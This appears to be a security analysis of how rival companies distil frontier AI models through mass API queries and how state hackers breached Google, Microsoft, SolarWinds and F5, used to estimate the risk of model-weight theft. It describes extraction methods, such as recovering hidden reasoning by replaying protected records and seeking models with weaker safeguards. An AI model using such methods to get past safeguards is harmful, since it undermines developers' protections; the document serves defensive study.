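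The company can also use the stronger model to remove errors and duplicates from training data, or to grade its own model's work. For example, the company's model might try to convert a whole program into another programming language. Judging the result takes a very capable model, so the company asks Claude whether each conversion worked and trains its own model on the attempts that passed.

Distillers most want the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because it includes the approaches the model tried and dropped. American developers therefore hide most of it and show customers a summary. OpenAI tested how much hiding the reasoning matters by training smaller models on programming and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

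### What distillation yields

A successful distiller gets a model with many of the original's skills for much less money and computing power, but the copy is less capable than the original. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, it said the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, CyberScoop reported.

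Distillation cannot yield the original model's weights. The copy has its own weights and often a different size and structure, and two models that agree on a million questions can disagree on the next one. A distiller also cannot collect answers that the model refuses to give. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.AI, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, and Anthropic says they did so because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

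Refusals do not completely prevent distillation from copying a skill. Anthropic's experiments suggest that general reasoning carries over to the distilled model, so that model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the collected answers barely cover those subjects.

Models that a developer keeps to itself are also out of reach, because outsiders cannot query them. Anthropic has not observed any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. The contractors' access to Mythos Preview shows that such limits can fail, but two weeks of use by a few enthusiasts is much smaller in scale than an industrial campaign.

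It is hard to measure how much distillation has improved Chinese models. CNAS points out that a proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the collected answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because programming skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about them. CNAS thinks the companies would not invest so heavily in distillation if it did not work, which is reasonable but does not show how large the benefit is.

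### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The most detailed official accusation comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

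The advisory also lists which models each company targeted. It alleges, for instance, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It calls DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 had already come out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both models, so the list may cover newer versions, but then the dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on any single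 entry.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this means awareness, not direction, and that even the awareness is only "likely". An outsider should therefore record the campaigns as the work of companies, not state operations, unless stronger evidence appears.

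### Anthropic's figures by company

Anthropic's September report attributes campaigns with high confidence to seven Chinese companies. Five of them also appear in the advisory, but Xiaomi and SenseTime do not. StepFun appears only in the advisory. Anthropic gave the number of exchanges for five companies, counting one request and its answer as an exchange. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

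| Company | Period counted | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.6 million | 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
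| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 1,500 |

The totals are misleading because they cover such different periods. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests per day. Some of the traffic was also not distillation in the narrow sense. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, and Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up answers it had already collected.

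According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, while the customers thought they were using a Chinese model. One customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person.

Anthropic gave no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, and Anthropic thinks the purpose was to harvest exchanges. A developer can hardly count this kind of copying, because the original requests may have come from ordinary users.

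All these figures come from a company that competes with the ones it accuses. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gave some of the evidence for its accusations, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for a campaign that began in July 2026, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link. The campaign involved 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts, according to Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

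### Theft or common practice

China's foreign ministry responded to the advisory the next day. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States to stop "making unfounded accusations and smearing China", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the ministry did not address the allegations against any particular company. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, but their silence is only weak evidence of guilt, since a company facing possible sanctions has reasons to say nothing even if it is innocent.

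A May commentary from China's Fudan University (2026) makes a more substantial defence, describing distillation as a "widely accepted industry technique" that American labs have recast as intellectual property theft. The technique is indeed widely accepted. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar. But OpenAI told US lawmakers that it does not allow anyone to use its outputs to build imitation frontier models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

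The disagreement is about permission. If Anthropic's account is right, the companies used stolen cards and fake identities, which would be fraud regardless of what they asked Claude. CNAS thinks some of this is probably criminal under American law. Buying conversation records from a vendor is less clear legally, and training on a model that OpenAI gives away is hard to call theft.

The word "theft" can mislead anyone judging security. The Washington Examiner's article on the Kratsios memo said that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models, although the memo was about distillation. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence of break-ins at AI developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators did not break the company's encryption, compromise a database or get direct access to stored user conversations.

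### What the campaigns show about defences

Distillation attacks test how well a developer can pick out abusive customers among millions of honest ones. Anthropic's record is mixed. It traced distillation traffic to named companies, and it caught MiniMax's earlier campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But Alibaba got answers to more than 151 million requests in three months, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool.

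Bans would have to be extremely fast to prevent the copying. CNAS cites an estimate that 16 million exchanges from earlier campaigns contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each. It also cites an estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1. If Alibaba's exchanges were about as long as those in the earlier campaigns, it could have collected 6.4 billion tokens in two to six hours at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

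Making each answer less useful may therefore work better than chasing accounts. O'Shei writes that OpenAI reported that, in its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. He objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. The agencies recommended secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers, which The Next Web criticised because some honest customers would get them too.

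Like other misuse by customers, these campaigns are very weak evidence of how well a developer protects its stored weights. A company that sells access to its models has to let strangers query them, so the campaigns are about equally likely whether the weights are well or poorly protected (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

The public record is much fuller for distillation than for weight theft, partly because distillers have to send their prompts to the developer's model, even when a transfer station disguises who is asking. Someone copying weights does not have to send the developer anything it will read. Anthropic has counted some 190 million exchanges, while no theft of weights has been publicly confirmed, but this contrast partly reflects how much easier distillation is to detect.

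### A flaw that exposed hidden reasoning

A flaw in OpenAI's service, published in October 2026, let researchers at the software security company Xint pass one model's hidden reasoning to another model, which returned it in readable form. This method falls somewhere between distillation and a break-in. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that the flaw was in a feature that compresses long conversations into an encrypted record. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October and paid a $6,000 reward.

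The researchers used the service as customers, but they obtained data that OpenAI had encrypted to keep customers from reading it. This makes the flaw better evidence about OpenAI's security engineering than ordinary distillation. OpenAI had already closed a similar gap in August, after a paper showed that a company's weaker models could reveal its stronger models' reasoning, but it did not notice the one in the compression feature. Xint found the flaw in August, and it stayed open for at least seven more weeks, although it is not clear when Xint told OpenAI.

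Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used a related method when distilling Claude, recovering its hidden reasoning by replaying its protected records in new sessions. Xint showed that the leak was possible but not how much a rival would have gained from it, because it did not train a model on what it extracted.

The flaw does not bring an attacker much closer to the weights, because the compression feature handled text the models had written and the weights never passed through it. An outsider might still trust OpenAI's weight protection slightly less, since a company that misses one gap may miss others.

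### Does distillation replace theft?

If Chinese companies can get most of a model's abilities by asking it questions, their government may see little point in a risky operation to steal the weights. The lack of known thefts could then mean that few have been attempted, which would make it weaker evidence of good defences.

An example with invented values shows how distillation could deter theft of a model's weights. Suppose a government values a leading model's weights at 100 and puts the effort and diplomatic risk of stealing them at 50. Stealing them would leave it 50 better off. But if distillation already gives its companies a copy worth 60, the weights add only 40, and stealing them would leave it 10 worse off. It then has no reason to steal them, even though the developer's defences are the same in both cases. Zhipu's staff made a similar choice on a smaller scale when they left Fable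 for models that were easier to distil.

The argument is weaker when an attacker wants something only the weights can provide. Someone who steals them has the exact model and can remove its safeguards to use abilities it would refuse to show a customer. Distilled copies also lack the original's safeguards, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported from the Kratsios memo, but a distiller can only learn from answers those safeguards allowed through. Distillation yields nothing from a model that the developer keeps internal, so in the invented example the copy is worth 0 instead of 60, and stealing the weights is worthwhile again.

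An intelligence service may also have different goals than a company. Alibaba wants a good product to sell, and a model slightly behind Claude can be one. A service that wants to find flaws in foreign networks has more use for the best hacking model in existence, which in 2026 was a restricted Anthropic model. The service would not necessarily cancel an operation because a Chinese company had a decent substitute. CNAS lists industrial espionage and distillation as separate parts of China's effort to catch up, and a government can pursue both.

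The argument also applies mainly to China. Training a model on another model's answers takes engineers and a great deal of computing power. North Korea has no AI company comparable to Alibaba, so it could not easily turn millions of answers into a strong model of its own, but it could use stolen weights without doing that training.

Distillation probably reduces the number of attempts to steal weights, especially for models that anyone can pay to use, but it is unlikely to have eliminated them. This effect could shrink if OpenAI's new protections work as well against real distillers as they did in its own tests, because copying its models would become more expensive and stealing their weights more attractive.

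## State intrusions at Google, Microsoft, SolarWinds and F5

To get a model's actual weights, rather than a copy distilled from its answers, a government would have to break in or recruit an insider. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has done this at a frontier developer. But hackers working for governments have broken into other leading technology firms, and some of those firms have published dates, entry points and lists of what they lost. Five of these intrusions are confirmed successes against rich, technically strong companies. The record on AI developers has no such cases, but using these five to estimate a rate for AI developers requires further assumptions.

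### Google's disclosure in January 2010

In *A new approach to China*, published on 12 January 2010, Google announced that intruders from China had stolen intellectual property from its corporate systems in an attack it had detected in mid-December. Google did not say what they took, how they got in or when, so the dwell time is unknown. It believed that one of their main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists and that they had failed. They reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the account's creation date.

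The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private specialists, investigated a later break-in at Microsoft. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the group looked for the source code behind account logins and the engineers who wrote it, and wanted to know where companies keep the cryptographic keys their login systems depend on. An attacker who controls a large provider's login system can get into many accounts without breaking into each one separately.

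Google found that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies in finance, technology, media, chemicals and internet services, and began notifying them. In March, Google (2010) called "more than twenty other U.S. companies" victims, a stronger term than "targeted". The review lists Yahoo, Adobe, Dow Chemical and Morgan Stanley among them and puts the total above two dozen.

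Of the more than twenty companies that had reason to speak publicly, very few did. According to the review, Google was the only one that both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China, so others may have admitted an attack without naming a culprit.

Google called disclosing the attack an "unusual step" and gave human rights and free speech as reasons for it. In the same statement, it said it would stop censoring its search results in China. The public therefore learned of a campaign against some of the world's largest firms partly because one victim was in a political dispute with the Chinese government. A company with no such dispute might have fixed the problem without disclosing it.

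### The SolarWinds campaign

In December 2020 FireEye, an American security firm, revealed that attackers had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. The Hacker News (2020) reported that they had got in through a tampered update to Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. The attackers had broken into SolarWinds and hidden malware in Orion, so customers installed the malware when they updated the program.

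The campaign began in the spring of 2020, according to *Nefarious SolarWinds Hackers Accessed Microsoft Exchange, Azure Security And Identity Source Code* (Ord, 2021). It therefore ran for roughly eight months before FireEye exposed it. Neither SolarWinds nor the American government agencies that the attackers entered had noticed the malware in SolarWinds' product. FireEye, unlike most victims, specializes in finding intruders.

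Microsoft was also a SolarWinds customer. It searched its systems for the same attackers, and found and removed the tampered software. On 31 December, Microsoft (2020) admitted that the intruders had also used one internal account to view source code in a number of its repositories. The account did not have permission to change anything.

Microsoft finished its investigation in February 2021. The intruders had studied parts of the code for Azure's identity and security features, the Exchange email software and Intune, which manages mobile devices, and had downloaded some of it, according to iTnews' *SolarWinds hackers studied Microsoft authentication, email source code*. In nearly all the repositories, they had opened only a few files, which they found by searching. They kept targeting Microsoft until January, although the company had been looking for them since December, according to CRN's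 *SolarWinds Hackers Kept Going After Microsoft Until January*.

Microsoft played down the loss. Many of its employees can read one another's code, so it plans its security assuming that attackers know the code too. That is reasonable for source code, because a well-designed program can stay secure even after attackers have read it. A developer cannot treat model weights the same way, because copying them is itself the harm. A similar intrusion would be a disaster for Anthropic if the attackers copied the weights of an unreleased Claude model.

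More encouragingly, CRN reports that the intruders at Microsoft did not get the company's privileged credentials, the passwords and keys that open its most sensitive systems. A capable state group spent weeks trying to get further into Microsoft, and by the company's account the inner defences held. Outsiders have only Microsoft's word for this, and its account of a later intrusion needed correcting.

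### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people through Microsoft's online mail service. The Cyber Safety Review Board links the group to the Chinese government. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador in Beijing, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

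When a person signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail service lets in anyone whose pass has a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so it could make its own passes without anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, the mail service for businesses and governments accepted it too. The group could therefore open almost any mailbox on that service.

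Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, but stopped that year after the process contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. If it had replaced the key on schedule, the stolen copy would have been useless by 2023.

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and an attacker with a quantum computer. In the one it favours, Microsoft believes the group had compromised an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks, a networking technology company, before Microsoft bought the company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer access to its own network, and the group used that access to get in. The group was inside Microsoft's network between April and August 2021 and looked for information about identity systems, but Microsoft has no direct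 evidence that it took the key then.

This leaves two different estimates of the dwell time. The group was in some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks, but if it took the key in 2021, it held one of Microsoft's most sensitive secrets for about two years before anyone noticed. Microsoft did not have the logs to determine which estimate is right. Google, by contrast, could reconstruct Linwei Ding's uploads back to the first day.

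The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff noticed odd activity in their mail system, and the next day they received alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule checked a log of who opens which mailboxes. Microsoft provided this log only to customers with a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had one. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the department investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft told the public on 11 July, 25 days later.

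Microsoft cancelled the key the group had been using to forge authentication tokens, and the group almost immediately switched to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. SweetSpecter had also used phishing against OpenAI's staff. An attacker's choice of method is therefore a poor guide to how capable it is.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It based this partly on controls that other cloud providers had and Microsoft lacked. It interviewed Amazon, Google and Oracle, which compete with Microsoft and had reason to describe their own controls generously, so the comparison may overstate their security. But the forgotten key and the compromised laptop were failures regardless of what competitors were doing.

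Google also told the Board that its researchers had connected at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 with the group that attacked Google in 2009, and with a 2011 theft from the security firm RSA. The attackers in that theft took the secrets behind login codes that tens of millions of people used. If the link is right, the same people have been seeking the keys to login systems for well over a decade. The other large providers worked to redesign their older systems after those attacks, and the Board criticised Microsoft for not redesigning its own.

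Microsoft's public account of the theft was wrong for half a year. Its post of 6 September 2023 said the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, and in November it admitted this to the Board. It told the Board that the errors were "not material" and corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. When OpenAI or Anthropic describes an incident, outsiders usually have no official inquiry to check the account against.

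### The old test account at Microsoft

The group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which carried out the SolarWinds campaign, broke into Microsoft again in late November 2023. The US and British governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Microsoft (2024), the group guessed the password of an old account left over from a test system and used the account's permissions to open a small share of the company's mailboxes, including those of senior executives and of security and legal staff. It seems to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about the group.

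The account did not require a second check at sign-in, such as a code sent to a phone. Microsoft (2024) said in its advice to other defenders that its current policies would have required one if the same team had set up the system that year, but those policies had not been applied to the old system. An ordinary criminal can guess a weak password, so a state group with far greater abilities entered one of the world's richest companies by a method that RAND would expect from its lower classes of attacker. The group then needed more skill to get from the test system to the executives' mail undetected.

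Microsoft's security team found the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began, by examining the company's logs. Microsoft told the public a week later. Of the five cases, this is the best evidence of a company detecting a state attacker by itself and disclosing it promptly.

The breach went further than Microsoft's first announcement suggested. On 19 January Microsoft wrote that it had no evidence of access to "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems". On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Some of those emails contained passwords or keys that customers had shared with Microsoft. The group had also increased parts of its attack, including password guessing, as much as tenfold in February.

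Microsoft's January statement is the only one in the five cases in which a victim specifically cleared its AI systems. In March Microsoft repeated its assurance only for the systems that serve customers and did not mention AI. The omission probably doesn't mean that the group had reached AI systems, since Microsoft was correcting its January statement and would have had reason to correct that part too. But an outsider who relied on the January wording about source code would have been wrong, and the wording about AI systems came from the same early investigation.

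Statements of this kind are more reliable when the company has had longer to investigate. Microsoft made its first one a week after discovering the intruders, when its investigation had barely started. Anthropic had been looking into its incident for nearly four months when it stated that contractors with access to Claude Mythos Preview had not taken any weights. Its statement deserves more trust for that reason, and because the contractors' key gave them no way to reach the weights.

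Microsoft also found that Midnight Blizzard had been targeting other organisations and began to notify them. *Microsoft Says State-Sponsored Attackers Accessed Senior Leaders' Emails* (Crouse, 2024) reports that the group also targeted Hewlett Packard Enterprise, although the attacks on the two companies may not have been related.

### The theft from F5, and SAP in 2026

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct and protect traffic to other organisations' applications. On 15 October 2025, it disclosed that a state attacker had been inside its systems. F5 wrote in its *Form 8-K* (2025), an official notice to investors, that it had learned of the intruder on 9 August. The intruder had long-term access to the system where F5 develops BIG-IP and to an internal store of engineering knowledge.

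The intruder copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the stolen files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 wrote that it knew of no critical undisclosed flaws, and of no undisclosed flaws being exploited. It also reported that neither it nor outside security firms had found any sign that the intruder had altered its software. An altered BIG-IP could have exposed F5's customers, who include 85 per cent of the Fortune 500, to an attack like the one on SolarWinds' customers.

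F5 did not say publicly how long the intruder had been inside or how it got in, so those details come from unnamed people F5 had briefed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that F5 told customers the hackers had been inside for at least 12 months. A later Bloomberg article, republished by Insurance Journal (2025), put the start in late 2023, which would make the dwell time about 20 months. According to its sources, the hackers got in through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and open to the internet. F5 had told customers that its staff had not followed the security guidelines it gives customers. The company declined to comment.

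The same sources blamed China, while F5 named no country. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the attackers used malware called Brickstorm, which a suspected Chinese group has used to stay hidden inside technology providers and law firms. The malware is the same type of evidence as SugarGh0st in the emails to OpenAI, and it is weak if several groups have it. F5 wrote only that it "learned" of the access, so it is unclear whether its own staff found the intruder or somebody else told them.

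The public learned of the F5 break-in 67 days after the company did. The four-day disclosure rule for listed companies allows a delay if the Justice Department decides that publication would be too dangerous, as it did for F5 on 12 September. The delay may well have protected customers, since F5 needed time to prepare fixes for flaws that the intruder now knew about. But it also means that the government and a company can both know about a state break-in for at least a month before the public does. A government would have at least as much reason to ask a company to delay disclosing a theft of model weights.

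In November 2026 SAP, the German business software maker, began investigating a suspected attack on its source code. Unknown attackers had gained access to its environment on GitHub, which also holds OpenAI's private code, according to *SAP investigates suspected attack impacting source code* (Jones, 2026). The target resembles those at Microsoft and F5, but criminals steal source code too, and nobody has publicly blamed a government. The case therefore doesn't belong on a list of state intrusions unless investigators find a link to a state.

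### How long intruders stay, and who finds them

Five cases are too few to show what usually happens. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for paying clients, gives broader figures in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers its 2025 investigations. The median dwell time, or how long intruders were present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. For espionage it was 122 days. Intrusions with Brickstorm, the malware that F5's attackers reportedly used, lasted 393 days on average.

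By these standards, Microsoft did well to find Midnight Blizzard in about seven weeks. The SolarWinds campaign ran for about twice the espionage median, and F5's intruder stayed for at least three times that median. These medians are probably too low because they leave out undiscovered intrusions, just as the delays in court records on insiders leave out undiscovered cases.

Victims also lose evidence when intruders go undetected for a long time. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. If the median dwell time for espionage is 122 days, at least half of espionage victims with 90-day logs will have deleted the record of how the intruder got in before anyone starts looking. This is one way a company can end up in Microsoft's position in 2023, when it knew about a theft but could not say when it had happened.

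Mandiant also records who first alerted the victim. The 2024 figure for attackers in the table is what remains after the other two.

| Who first alerted the victim | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider, such as a security firm or the police | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 14% | 44% |

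Ransomware attackers, who lock up files for payment, often announce themselves and spies do not, so the overall figures understate how often outsiders alert the victims of spies. In the table, attackers announced themselves in 44 per cent of ransomware cases but only 14 per cent of all cases, which means ransomware made up at most 32 per cent of the total (14 divided by 44). At that maximum, outsiders alerted 43 per cent of the other victims. The true figure for cases without ransomware therefore lies between 34 and 43 per cent. The share for espionage alone could be higher still, but Mandiant's headline figures do not separate it.

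Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of victims. A company that catches an intruder within an hour may never hire Mandiant, so Mandiant's figures may overstate how much victims in general depend on outsiders to detect intrusions. The share of victims who learned of an intrusion from outsiders fell from 43 to 34 per cent in one year, which suggests that detection improved, though a change in the mix of clients could explain part of the fall.

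Technology firms were the most frequent targets in the investigations covered by *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), at 17 per cent, ahead of finance at 14.6 per cent. Attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, which accounted for 32 per cent of intrusions. Email phishing fell to 6 per cent from 14 per cent a year earlier, partly because filters now stop so much of it. Because so few successful intrusions begin with phishing, outsiders can learn only a limited amount about OpenAI's security from the phishing emails it blocked.

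### Neglected systems and outside warnings

All the firms in these five cases had money and skilled engineers, and several, including Microsoft, FireEye and F5, sold security products. The table compares how the attackers got in and who detected them.

| Case | Way in | Time inside | Who noticed | Time from discovery to public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Google | About four weeks |
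| SolarWinds campaign, 2020 | Tampered software update | About eight months | FireEye, a customer of SolarWinds | Weeks at most |
| Microsoft's signing key, 2023 | Stolen key from 2016; theft unexplained | At least six weeks | The State Department, a customer of Microsoft | 25 days |
| Microsoft executives' mail, 2023–24 | Old test account | About seven weeks | Microsoft | Seven days |
| F5, 2023–25 | Its own software, left exposed | 12 to 20 months | Not disclosed | 67 days |

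In three of the five cases, if the unnamed sources on F5 are right, attackers got in where the company had failed to apply a precaution it knew about. Microsoft had kept a key it should have retired, and its newer rules did not cover a test account. F5 had not followed its own advice. Microsoft similarly let a laptop from Affirmed Networks onto its network without discovering that it was compromised.

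A large company has many thousands of accounts, keys and servers, and it focuses on the ones it is working on. An intruder can look for one the company has forgotten. Spending more on the most important systems does not remove this weakness unless the company also finds the forgotten accounts, keys and servers and cuts them off from everything valuable.

SolarWinds' customers are the exception, because they had installed an official update, as security specialists advise. FireEye was a careful company and still lost its tools because it trusted a supplier that had been less careful or less lucky. Anthropic's contractors also got in through a supplier, so any estimate of a developer's security should include both its old systems and its suppliers.

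AI developers are younger than Microsoft and probably have fewer systems left over from 2016, but companies can neglect newer systems too. Hacktron got into OpenAI's forum through a component that was about a year out of date, and Anthropic left its human feedback platforms out of its February 2026 risk report.

The stolen material was also much smaller than a set of model weights can be. At a generous 100 kilobytes each, the State Department's 60,000 emails total 6 gigabytes, less than a hundredth the size of a terabyte of weights. A signing key is smaller than a photograph. Limits on outgoing data could delay the theft of weights by months, but they would have done little to protect a key or a few files of source code. These cases are therefore better evidence that states can get inside such firms than that they can steal large amounts of data from them.

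Outsiders did much to discover the intrusions. A customer told SolarWinds that its product contained malware, and a customer told Microsoft that someone was reading government email. Microsoft searched for intruders in December 2020 after FireEye's announcement. Google alerted more than twenty other companies, though some of them may already have known. Among these firms, only Google, FireEye and, in 2024, Microsoft clearly found state intruders without being told where to look.

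Those warnings were possible because the attackers had many victims, and one alert victim was enough to expose a campaign. If each of the 22 organisations that Storm-0558 entered had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one noticed was 68 per cent. With three organisations, it would have been 14 per cent. Microsoft believes that the group limited its targets to avoid detection, and the group could have chosen even fewer.

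A government that wants one developer's weights needs to breach only that developer. It can then run the model on its own computers, whereas Storm-0558 had to return to Microsoft's servers each time it wanted to read more mail. The developer's customers would notice nothing, because the model would keep working as before. Any warning from outside the developer would have to come from a supplier the thief had used to get in, or from an intelligence agency that noticed the copy abroad.

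## Whether those intrusions predict breaches at AI developers

State hackers got into Google in 2009 and into Microsoft three times between 2020 and 2023. If two of the richest technology companies in the world could not keep them out, it seems natural to expect the same at OpenAI and Anthropic. The strength of this argument depends on how often such firms suffer state intrusions, a rate that an outsider can use as a prior for a particular developer.

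### From past cases to a rate

The outsider first chooses a group of organisations that resemble AI developers, then divides the number of known state intrusions in that group by its firm-years (five firms over ten years make 50 firm-years). Because some intrusions never become public, the outsider also has to raise the intrusion count by a guess at how many are missing.

The hardest part of predicting breaches at AI developers from past intrusions is choosing which organisations to compare them with. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Someone estimating the chance that a particular aeroplane will crash could use the crash record of all aeroplanes, of that model or of that airline, and would get a different answer each time. An AI developer could likewise be grouped with technology companies, with young companies or with organisations that hold secrets governments want.

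Other writers have compared AI developers with other groups. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* starts with the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone, and China still stole many of the plans. Government agencies are another possible comparison. Kelly (2026), in *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA*, describes a long campaign by one state-backed group. For spies on the staff, Dean (2025) drew on the Manhattan Project in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. He assumed that about 0.5 per cent of the people with access to a leading developer's secrets were leaking them.

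Each of these groups has a problem. Nobody has published how many agencies or weapons programmes the same hackers attacked without success, so their success rate can't be calculated. The Manhattan Project recruited in wartime, when the Soviet Union was an ally and some of the project's scientists sympathised with it. The largest technology firms are easier to use for comparison because there are only a few of them, the press follows them closely, and they run the same kinds of systems as AI developers.

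### A worked example

As an illustration, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft had four intrusions from 2009 to 2025, counting only those in which hackers tied to a government got into the firm's own systems and the firm admitted it. These were the attack on Google and, at Microsoft, the SolarWinds campaign, the stolen signing key and the break-in to executives' mail. Four intrusions over 85 firm-years (five firms for 17 years) is a rate of 4.7 per cent a year for each firm.

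At that rate, an AI developer has a 95.3 per cent chance of getting through a year without an intrusion. Four developers over three years make 12 developer-years, so the chance that none of them has an intrusion in that time is 0.953 to the power of 12, or 56 per cent. That leaves a 44 per cent chance of at least one.

If only one intrusion in three becomes public, the true count is 12, the rate is 14.1 per cent and the chance of at least one intrusion is 84 per cent. The chance that the public hears of one stays at 44 per cent. If only one in ten becomes public, the chance of at least one intrusion is above 99 per cent. The estimate therefore depends more on the guess about hidden cases than on anything an outsider can count.

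Some evidence suggests that the correction should be large. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, who compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later exposed. Share prices fell by 0.72 per cent in the month after a company promptly disclosed an attack, and by 3.56 per cent when someone else revealed it. The researchers concluded that companies hide their more severe attacks. They estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors see a 40 per cent chance that one has happened.

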